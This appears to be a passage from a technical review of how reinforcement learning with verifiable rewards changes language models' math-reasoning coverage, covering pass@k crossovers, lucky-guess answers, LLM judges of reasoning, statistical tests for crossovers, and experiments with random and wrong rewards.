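Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). Every threshold has equal weight at k = 1, but at k = 256, thresholds below 1% have 92% of the weight. Pass@256 is therefore close to the share of problems the model solves at least a fraction of a percent of the time, and it hardly changes if the model solves those problems more often.

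Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on five kinds of problem from OMEGA and tested on variants unlike those in training. Before training, it solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After training, these figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. The model became much more reliable, which the sharpening view also predicts. A low success rate doesn't prove that the model is guessing, since it may occasionally find a valid solution to a hard problem.

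### The lucky-guess objection

Many math benchmarks use short answers, often integers, so a model can reach the right one by faulty reasoning. If this happens on 1% of attempts, the chance that it happens at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On average, it would get about 19 of the 30 problems in a year's set. In the OMEGA probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, the test answers took only 30 different values, and the base model's pass@k reached 100% at 8,192 attempts.

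Lucky guesses could produce a crossover because they favour the model with more varied answers. Suppose neither model can work out the answer to a problem. The base model spreads its guesses over many numbers and hits the right one 1% of the time. The trained model nearly always repeats the same wrong number and hits the right one 0.01% of the time. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of giving at least one correct answer, while the trained model has less than a 3% chance.

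*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024 of a base model reaching the correct answer through wrong reasoning. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every rhombus with its corners on a given hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, for which the squared diagonal is 960. It also put a corner in the wrong place, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

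### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K to exclude correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. It is calculated like ordinary pass@k, but an attempt succeeds only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model gives 10 correct answers to a problem in 1,024 attempts, all by faulty reasoning, it scores 1 on pass@1024 and 0 on CoT-Pass@1024.

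There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They instructed it to go through each solution step by step, list any missing steps and any errors in calculation, logic or concepts, and then answer yes or no. It judged each solution three times, and the researchers report results under three rules, which require at least one, at least two, or all three approvals. They also read some solutions themselves, especially for problems where pass@k was slightly above zero but no reasoning had passed.

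They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Two larger judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gave slightly lower scores but the same pattern.

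The other three benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model produced acceptable reasoning for most problems if it had enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO trained only on math problems with integer answers. They also tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which started from a distilled model that already reasoned at length. At large k it had no clear lead over that model on either AIME set, even on CoT-Pass@K. The results on their own measure therefore suggest expansion for one pair of models and mostly sharpening for another.

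### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

The verifier never looks at the reasoning, so it may seem surprising that the reasoning improves at all. Wen and colleagues explain this with a short theorem. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for faulty reasoning. They assume that α is greater than β, which they call the Logic Prior. They also assume that groups are large and contain both right and wrong answers. The average GRPO advantages are then

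correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the mean reward is 0.26 and σ is about 0.44, so correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning −0.36. Training therefore tends to make correct reasoning more common.

This result holds on average, but a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer gets the same positive advantage as a sound one, so a model may keep a bad habit that often leads to right answers. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the training problems correctly nearly every time. For a typical problem of this kind, the judge still found faults in about 30% of the solutions with correct answers. By then, all the answers in each group for these problems were correct, so training could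 no longer remove the errors.

The theorem describes sharpening, a shift of probability towards correct reasoning that the model already produces. It does not show that training adds new solutions, and it covers only the training problems. For new problems, Wen and colleagues rely on the measured curves, which depend on the judge.

### How well the judges check

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this judge and two larger ones by planting errors in 720 correct solutions by recent Qwen models. They edited each solution in several ways. One edit changed a number in the middle of the reasoning. Another changed only the final answer, and a third put the same wrong answer everywhere the right one had appeared. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning.

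| Version of the solution | Original judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number in the middle changed | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Wrong answer substituted throughout | 62% | 25% | 54% |

Changing the number did not affect any judge's acceptance rate. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and the original judge accepted most wrong answers too. Different judges can miss the same errors, so the agreement between judges that Wen and colleagues report is weaker support than it seems.

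However, these edits are milder than mistaking a rhombus for a square. A single altered number in a long solution may look like a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each one affected later steps. The judges do reject weaker models' work more often. Qwen3.6 accepted 94.8% of the correct answers from recent models but only 61.6% of those from Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied. Requiring approved reasoning lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the recent ones. The measure may therefore have been informative in the original experiment, but it adds little to pass@k for newer models.

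Judging errors also accumulate with k. If a model makes a lucky guess on 1% of attempts and the judge accepts a tenth of those guesses, the model has a 64% chance of having at least one accepted in 1,024 attempts. This leniency would tend to help the model that guesses more, so it can't easily explain why the trained model stayed ahead. A judge that is too strict with brief or untidy solutions could explain it, because base models often write such solutions.

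*Steepest Paths First* (2026) looked for this bias by testing its judge on 150 correct answers from each model setting, all to easier problems, and comparing it with a second judge. The paper then gave models 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems and counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was sound. The base model solved 5 problems with its long-reasoning setting, called thinking mode, switched off and 25 with it on. The reinforcement-learning models solved between 23 and 30. Most of the difference therefore came from switching on a mode that the base model already had. A low CoT-Pass@K score may mean only that the prompt did not lead the base model to write out its reasoning.

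### Checks by hand and the evidence from code

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, and they read solutions themselves. They looked at problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, where guesses matter most, and checked whether at least one correct answer had valid reasoning.

| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
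| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual math problems | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(They left out a seventh AIME problem for the base model because its solution skipped steps and they could not decide whether it was valid.)

One valid solution shows that a base model can solve a problem within the budget, even if most of its other correct answers were guesses. But the samples are small, and five out of six is compatible with a true share from 36% to nearly 100%. The GSM8K figure is more precise, but GSM8K problems are grade-school level, and the dispute is about harder ones.

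Before reading the AIME solutions, Yue and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30. The crossover remained on those 18, so easily guessed problems were not its only cause. But the removal of 12 problems suggests that guessing is a serious risk on the full set, which Wen and colleagues used.

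Even human readers have to decide how strict to be. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution as an example of correct reasoning, although it contains two arithmetic slips. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and the answer is right. Many teachers would give the solution most of the marks because the method is sound, but it should fail under the instructions that Wen and colleagues gave their judge.

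Code avoids most of these difficulties, since lucky passes are rare. Yue and colleagues still found crossovers there, with a 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks and with the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, so lucky guesses don't explain the crossover in general. But when Wen and colleagues tested two other models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, the trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench that they tried. Guessing can't explain that lead either, so the difference between the two results more likely comes from the starting models and the training.

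On math, some of the base models' successes at large k are lucky, probably many of them on AIME, so pass@k overstates what those models can do. The hand checks and the code results make it unlikely that luck explains all the crossovers. CoT-Pass@K measures the right thing, but its judges are too unreliable to show how large the effect of luck is.

### When extra attempts are useful

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to measure a model's potential, not its practical value. A user who makes 256 attempts still has to choose one answer. Majority voting fails if the correct answer appears in 1% of attempts and some wrong answer appears in 20%. Choosing with a reward model works better, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that on AIME it still recovered far fewer correct answers than pass@k counted. The gap shrank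 when people checked the reasoning, because many of the additional successes under pass@k were right answers reached through faulty reasoning.

Even a fairly accurate checker can accept more wrong answers than correct ones when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of 256 answers are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. On average it accepts between two and three correct answers and about five wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about a third of the time.

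Coverage is most valuable where checking almost never makes errors, as with formal proofs or programs that have thorough tests. There, a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts can be more useful than a trained model that solves it once in 20,000. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the term "boundary" problems for those the base model can't solve reliably in one attempt but can solve with repeated attempts.

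## Whether the crossovers are real and which problems are lost

In many of the reported crossovers, the trained model is only a few points behind its base model, sometimes on a benchmark of 30 problems, so the gap could be luck. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, developed a test that separates real crossovers from chance ones, applied it to public models, and examined which problems the trained models had lost.

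### Why separate error bars cannot show a crossover

Yang works with the difference between the two curves on the same problems:

D(k) = trained model's pass@k − base model's pass@k

A crossover means that D is positive at some k and negative at some larger k. This is a claim about at least two points on the curve at once, while an ordinary 95% error bar covers only one. Anyone who checks 128 values of k for an error bar that excludes zero has many chances to find one by luck.

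The usual correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It is far too strict here because the estimates of pass@64 and pass@65, for example, come from the same answers to the same problems. When one is too high or too low, the other nearly always is too, so 128 such tests amount to only a few independent ones.

Yang instead builds a band that covers the whole curve.

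1. For each problem, compute the difference between the two models' estimated pass@k at every k. The average over problems is the estimate of D(k).
2. Draw one random number per problem from a normal distribution, multiply that problem's deviations from the average by it at every k, and add up the results. This gives an artificial error curve. Because each problem keeps the same multiplier throughout, the errors at neighbouring values of k stay as closely linked as they are in the real data.
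3. Record the largest error on the curve, in standard errors. Repeat this 4,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the repetitions exceed.
4. Draw the band that many standard errors above and below the estimated curve.

An ordinary error bar extends 1.96 standard errors each way. In Yang's main comparison, the band extends about 2.55, while a Bonferroni band would extend about 3.5. In simulations of a model pair with a small real loss, Yang's narrower band detected the loss 22% of the time and Bonferroni 11%.

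The band supports a crossover only if it lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k. The table shows part of the result for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

| Attempts (k) | Estimated D(k) | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.6 | +6.6 to +8.6 |
| 10 | +1.0 | +0.1 to +2.0 |
| 24 | −0.1 | −1.2 to +0.9 |
| 61 | −1.2 | −2.5 to −0.01 |
| 128 | −2.0 | −3.6 to −0.4 |

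The estimated curve turns negative at 22 attempts, but the data place the first real loss only somewhere between 11 and 61.

### Retesting the published models

Yang first compared nine public models with their base models, with each answer limited to between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, as in earlier work. The test set had 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data. The nine included the four SimpleRL-Zoo models on which Yue and colleagues based much of their case.

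Six of the nine estimated curves crossed, including all four from SimpleRL-Zoo. Only one, the version trained from Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. It did so narrowly, since the top of its band fell below zero only from 114 attempts onwards, and by less than a tenth of a point. Testing several models also makes it more likely that one will meet the criterion by chance. After Yang corrected for this within each group of models, no crossover remained significant. The p-value for the Qwen2.5-7B pair was 0.017, above the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

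The published curves were weaker evidence than they looked, but these results do not show that the original crossovers were flukes. At 128 attempts, the three Qwen-based SimpleRL-Zoo models that had crossed were 1.7 to 2.5 points behind their base models, about the same as the deficit in the table above. The test also had little power in some cases, so failing to confirm a crossover with this much data is only weak evidence against it. For ProRL's model at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts would detect the loss only 21% of the time.

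### Answers that run out of tokens

A response that reaches the token limit before giving a final answer counts as wrong. Base models that reason at length hit the limit more often than their trained versions, so the choice of limit can change the outcome of a comparison. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Unfinished answers, base model | Unfinished answers, DeepScaleR | D(1) | D at the largest k tested | Crossover |
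|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

With an 8,000-token limit, the trained model seems to gain 19 points over the base model on the first attempt. More than half of that gain disappears when both models have enough tokens to finish. The short limit also hides the crossover, because it leaves the base model far fewer chances to solve a problem. But on 500 new problems with a 16,000-token limit, the crossover did not recur within 64 attempts.

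A short token limit can also bias the comparison against the trained models. On 542 programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model on the first attempt, and neither was significantly worse at any k. With a 2,000-token limit, half of the base model's answers and 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers were cut off, and both trained models did significantly worse than the base model at every k up to 64.

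Raising the token limit does not always help a model finish its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to end its answer 78% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 77% of the time at 32,000. The smallest SimpleRL-Zoo model, which was trained from it, leads it by 38 points at 128 attempts, and part of that lead may come from learning to stop. The larger Qwen2.5 base models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, rarely ran out of tokens, so the limit cannot explain the crossovers that Yue and colleagues reported for them.

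### A test on new problems at 32,000 tokens

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data and settled on the method of analysis before sampling. Four trained models and their two base models each made 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | D(1) | D(128) | First loss, 95% range |
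|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 11 to 61 attempts |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 12 to 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No supported loss |

Both small models show a crossover that remains supported after correction for multiple tests. Their base model still left 7.8% of its answers unfinished, which lowers its score. This could have inflated the small models' lead at small k, but it can't have caused their deficit at large k. Yang therefore recalculated the DeepScaleR result, counting some of the base model's unfinished wrong answers as correct. The crossover remained supported until more than 83% of those answers were counted as correct.

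ProRL's result counts against its developers' claim that long training expands what a model can solve, at least for competition math within 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter results are equally strong evidence against treating the crossover as a general law. They do not show that size makes the difference, since different teams trained these models on different data. A loss might also appear with more attempts or outside math, as it did for Skywork-OR1-7B in Wu and colleagues' counts.

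### Equally hard problems with opposite outcomes

The base model shared by the two smaller pairs solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the second. If the success rate on the second problem had stayed at 14 in 128, the chance of 128 straight failures would be less than one in two million. When Yang split ProRL's answers into two halves of 64, the first problem had 53 correct answers in one half and 52 in the other.

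Across this pair of problems, the average success rate rose from 11% to 41%, while the number solved within 128 attempts fell from two to one. Training can therefore raise the average while lowering coverage if it drives apart the success rates of problems that started with equal ones.

Most earlier explanations assume that a single rule maps a problem's success rate before training to its rate afterward, raising it for easy problems and lowering it for hard ones. Yang tested this assumption on 20 sets of results, including some on code and some from two non-Qwen base models, and rejected it every time. The assumption had produced most of the apparent harm to hard problems. On the log-odds scale, where p becomes log(p / (1 − p)), a slope above 1 means that training widens the gap between easy and hard problems. The fitted slope for ProRL was 1.81 under a single rule and 0.84 when the fit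 allowed equally hard problems to have different success rates after training.

Yang then simulated what would happen if every problem got the average outcome for its starting difficulty. ProRL's crossover vanished, and DeepScaleR's moved from 23 attempts to 51. The spread in outcomes therefore explains all of ProRL's crossover but only part of DeepScaleR's, because DeepScaleR also did slightly worse on average on the hardest problems.

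The distribution of the base model's wrong answers may determine whether training raises or lowers its accuracy on a problem. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time. If the other 90% all goes to one wrong answer, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them cuts the correct answer to about 1%. If the 90% is spread evenly over 18 wrong answers, the same sharpening raises the correct answer to about 18%. The model receives no reward on a new problem, so a general tendency to favor its most likely answer would have this effect there.

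### The locked problems

When k equals the number of attempts made, a problem counts as solved if the model got it right at least once. The difference between the curves then becomes simple accounting:

D(n) = (newly solved problems − newly lost problems) / all problems

Yang calls the lost problems "locked", meaning that the base model solved each one at least once in n attempts and the trained model never did. The table gives the counts for the 1,060 problems, with the number of newly solved problems calculated from this identity and Yang's figures.

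| Trained model | Newly solved | Locked | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 12 | 33 | −21 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11 | 33 | −22 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 22 | 14 | +8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 21 | 22 | −1 |

For each of the two small models, the entire deficit at large k therefore comes from 33 problems, about 3% of the set. Yang shows that every crossover disappears when these problems are removed, but at k = 128 this is guaranteed, because the difference is problems gained minus problems lost and cannot be negative once the lost ones are removed. The informative findings are the small number of lost problems and what the trained models do on them.

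Some of the 33 losses are probably due to chance. The base model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems exactly once, and a model with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 would fail all 128 attempts about 37% of the time. Across all the problems the base model rarely solved, chance alone would leave about 13 with no success even if DeepScaleR were exactly as good as the base model at each one. More sampling can separate real losses from bad luck. In the earlier test at 16,000 tokens, ProRL had 22 locked problems, and 13 of them still had no success after 4,352 attempts each, so most of those losses were real or very nearly so.

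On the locked problems, the trained models finish their answers and get them wrong. More than 99% of DeepScaleR's 4,224 answers ended normally with a boxed result, and a more lenient check found no correct answers that the verifier had missed. A single wrong result made up 51% to 58% of the answers to a typical locked problem, compared with 32% for similarly hard problems that DeepScaleR could still solve. DeepScaleR repeated the base model's most common wrong answer on about half of the problems where there was one.

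One of these problems is to find the volume left in a cube of side 1 after removing every point less than 3/5 from a corner in taxicab distance (the distance travelled parallel to the edges). The region around each corner has a volume of 9/250. Subtracting eight of these leaves 89/125, which DeepScaleR gave as its answer in 125 of 128 attempts. But regions at neighbouring corners overlap, because 3/5 + 3/5 is more than 1. The 12 overlaps have a total volume of 1/250, so the correct answer is 179/250. The base model found it once, with the right reasoning. In one attempt, DeepScaleR wrote that 3/5 + 3/5 = 6/5 > 1 but concluded from this that the regions do not overlap.

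Yang also tested whether a good start would help ProRL. For each of nine problems that ProRL had the most trouble solving, all from the 16,000-token test, Yang took a complete base-model solution with the correct answer, gave ProRL the opening, and had it continue 32 times.

| Opening supplied | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 tokens | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 tokens | 2 of 288 |
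| 2,048 tokens | 6 of 256 |
| 4,096 tokens | 44 of 256 |

One problem accounts for 32 of the 44 successes at the longest length, and only 12 of the 224 attempts on the others succeeded. The model's mistake is therefore not confined to its first few steps. However, the test covers only nine problems, which Yang chose because ProRL kept failing at them.

Wrong answer keys could explain some of the locked problems. If a key is wrong, a model that becomes more reliable will consistently give the correct answer and score zero, while its less consistent base model may occasionally give the listed one. The lenient check would not reveal this because it used the same key. The key to the cube problem is right, but eight of the nine problems in the continuation test come from a large training collection, where errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

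### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from them why problems are lost. Yang therefore trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems. Their group sizes were 4, 8 or 16 rollouts, and one run had a tenfold weaker penalty for drifting from the base model. The fifth model used supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 of these problems that came with reference solutions.

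The test set had 3,000 new problems. All six models, including the base, made 256 attempts at each. Every model then made 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved 8 times or fewer. Every model had solved each of the other 2,300 more than 8 times, so Yang could safely count them as solved at large k.

| Model | First falls behind | Difference at k = 4,096, in problems | 95% band, in problems |
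|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | k = 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | k = 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | k = 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | k = 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

All four GRPO models fall behind the base model near k = 200 and are still behind at 4,096. The deficits are only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, and every GRPO band at k = 4,096 includes zero. Only the run with groups of 8 has a supported crossover, with the first loss between 95 and 791 attempts. The agreement among the four runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four are compared with the same base answers on the same problems. On the first attempt, by contrast, GRPO with groups of 8 gained 23 points, or about 690 problems.

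Supervised fine-tuning gained only 12 points on the first attempt but stayed ahead throughout. Unlike GRPO, it had the advantage of learning from solutions that somebody else had written. The experiment adds to earlier evidence that outside solutions can extend coverage, but it does not show that supervised training would do so with only the model's own answers.

Training reduced the variety of answers, as expected. On an earlier set of 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem in 256 attempts, compared with 8.6 for the fine-tuned model and about 4 for the GRPO models. One problem asked for the bound guaranteed by Chebyshev's inequality, a general rule about how far values can stray from their average. The base model gave the right bound once in 256 attempts and most often used an approximation that assumes a normal distribution. The fine-tuned model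 gave the right bound 39 times. None of the four GRPO models ever gave it, and each gave the result of the approximation more than 80% of the time.

### Rare solutions that never reach the update

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) instead attributes the loss to sampling during training. It focuses on "boundary" problems, defined as those the model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 rollouts has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer, which gives GRPO no training signal. If updates from other problems make the rare solution even less likely before GRPO has reinforced it, the model may never sample it again.

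The paper simplifies this into a threshold. Problems that start above a certain success rate end up always solved, and those below it never solved. Yang objects that this is another single rule, which the two AIME problems contradict. The objection refutes the threshold but not the idea behind it, because whether a rare solution turns up in time is partly luck, so equally hard training problems could end differently. Yang accepts that missed groups are a natural source of the spread.

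A more serious objection is that both studies measured losses on problems outside the training set, which never had training groups. Groups that miss the correct answer can affect these problems only indirectly, through what the model learns from the training problems. Yang's controlled runs also showed no benefit from groups of 16 over groups of 4, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because at a success rate of 1%, even a group of 16 misses the correct answer 85% of the time.

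The proposed remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples 8 answers to each training problem from the unchanged base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training; otherwise, the method replaces the GRPO objective with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty applies to about 70% of the problems. The paper tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, averaging three training runs each for GRPO and anchoring, but running the other variants only once.

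| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO without the protected problems | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| GRPO with a random 70% protected | 22.4% | 69.7% |

Anchoring improved both scores in all three runs. Ordinary GRPO's deficit of 0.8 points is less certain, because the three runs vary enough that there may have been no loss. Leaving out the hard problems gave part of the benefit. Stopping early kept the whole pass@1 gain and gave better coverage, which supports the view that late training causes much of the damage to coverage.

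The paper reports that GRPO lost 654 boundary problems from a set of 3,000, compared with 91 with anchoring. The 654 figure is the most striking in the paper but also the least reliable, because the paper elsewhere gives GRPO's losses over all problems as only 201 and does not explain the discrepancy.

Anchoring also keeps out of training the kind of problem that Chen and colleagues found best for coverage. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' algorithm penalised wrong answers even when every answer in a group was wrong. Hard problems may help or harm depending on how the update uses them.

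In a third study, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which a model trains on its own successful rollouts affects coverage. They collected the rollouts with positive advantage from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training of fresh copies of the base model, one in the original order and the other in random order. On math with Qwen2.5-3B, pass@64 was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the random order. The original order gave lower coverage in five of six combinations of model and task, and very slightly higher coverage in the sixth, which used logic puzzles.

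The two copies learned from identical data, so something about the sequence causes forgetting. As the model changes, different problems produce a learning signal, training reinforces different solutions, and the model gradually loses earlier ones. It can also lose solutions to problems it has mastered. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* that these problems produce no signal of their own, while updates from other problems continue to affect how the model answers them.

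Shen and colleagues suggest storing past successes and mixing them back into training. Doing this with the copy trained in the original order raised its pass@64 on the same math task by 7.2 points. They report that the method also improves coverage in reinforcement learning without lowering pass@1. Unlike anchoring, it can protect solutions that the model found only during training.

### What a sound comparison must state

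Token limits can reverse a result, so a comparison should report the limit, the share of answers each model left unfinished, and the effect of a longer limit. Yang's own controlled runs used a limit of 3,072 tokens. At that limit, the same base model had left 12.8% of its answers unfinished on another problem set. This handicaps the base model, so it cannot explain why GRPO falls behind when many attempts are allowed, but it may exaggerate GRPO's gains on the first attempt.

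The number of problems matters more than most published comparisons allow for. Extra attempts reduce only the uncertainty about each problem's success rate, while extra problems also reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Yang estimates that, under the same strict threshold, about a million answers would have an 88% chance of detecting a loss like DeepScaleR's at 16,000 tokens if spread over 4,000 problems, but only a 49% chance if spread over 1,000. AIME has far too few problems to meet this standard. Yue and colleagues compared the AIME 2024 problems that each model solved and found four losses and no gains. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

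The number of attempts per problem must be at least as large as the largest k in the claim. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and one that solves it once in 100,000 will both usually fail all of 256 attempts, but over 4,096 attempts the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second has a 4% chance. Yang tried to predict the controlled results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256 and got the wrong sign for both GRPO with groups of 4 and supervised fine-tuning. The curves can also cross more than once. Liu constructed examples with up to six crossings, so a lead at one k doesn't guarantee a lead at a much larger k.

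Finally, anyone comparing models must report how much the test problems overlap with the training data. Half of Yang's first test set came from DeepScaleR's training data, and DeepScaleR's lead at small k was larger on that half than on MATH-500. Training on the test problems can therefore exaggerate the gain at small k. The 1,060 new problems were not in DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning data, but they come from public contests and exams that may be in the base models' pretraining data.

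## Random and wrong rewards that raised math scores

Pass@k comparisons measure what a model can solve before and after training. Another test is to make the reward uninformative and see how much of the gain remains. If answers are rewarded by coin flip and the model still improves almost as much, it did not learn that improvement from the reward. Either the base model already had the ability, or its score before training was measured too low.

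In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models with random rewards and reported a large gain in math scores. Critics replied that much of the gain came from underestimating the untrained model's score.

### Six rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the problems collected by the DeepScaleR project. At each step, the model generated 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, and they used these 1,024 rollouts for eight weight updates. The training had no penalty for drifting from the base model. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its score after 300 steps with each reward.

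| Reward | Rollouts that earned it | Score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those with the right answer | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| One example | Those with the right answer to a single training problem | 75.4% | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | Those matching the most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 73.5% | 24.1 |
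| Random | Each one with probability 0.5 | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 |

These figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper, and they changed by several points between drafts. A month earlier, co-author Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gave gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for format rewards, the reverse of their order in the June version.

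Most of these rewards can teach the model something. The format reward ignores correctness, but it trains the model to put its answer where the grading program looks. To earn the reward for matching a wrong answer, the model has to finish its solution and state a result. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so mostly sound reasoning can still earn the reward. Some of the answers may even be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a different study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as labels, and found that 16.4% of them were correct because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer.

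Only the random reward has no relation to what the model writes. It is as likely to reinforce a wrong answer as a right one, so every answer's expected advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001. All four eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, although at 0.001 only about one rollout in each batch of 1,024 earned a reward. A probability of zero changed nothing, because every advantage is zero when all rewards are identical. They attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule.

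### Other models and newer problems

The effect depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models: four Llama, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 and two OLMo2. Both Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers. The Llama and OLMo2 models nearly always stayed flat or got worse when rewarded for format, for wrong answers or at random. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

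Earlier training can affect the outcome even within one model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and the results differed.

This was awkward for the many published papers that had tested new training methods only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on a wider range of models: training on a single example and training on the model's own majority answers. Both methods improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others.

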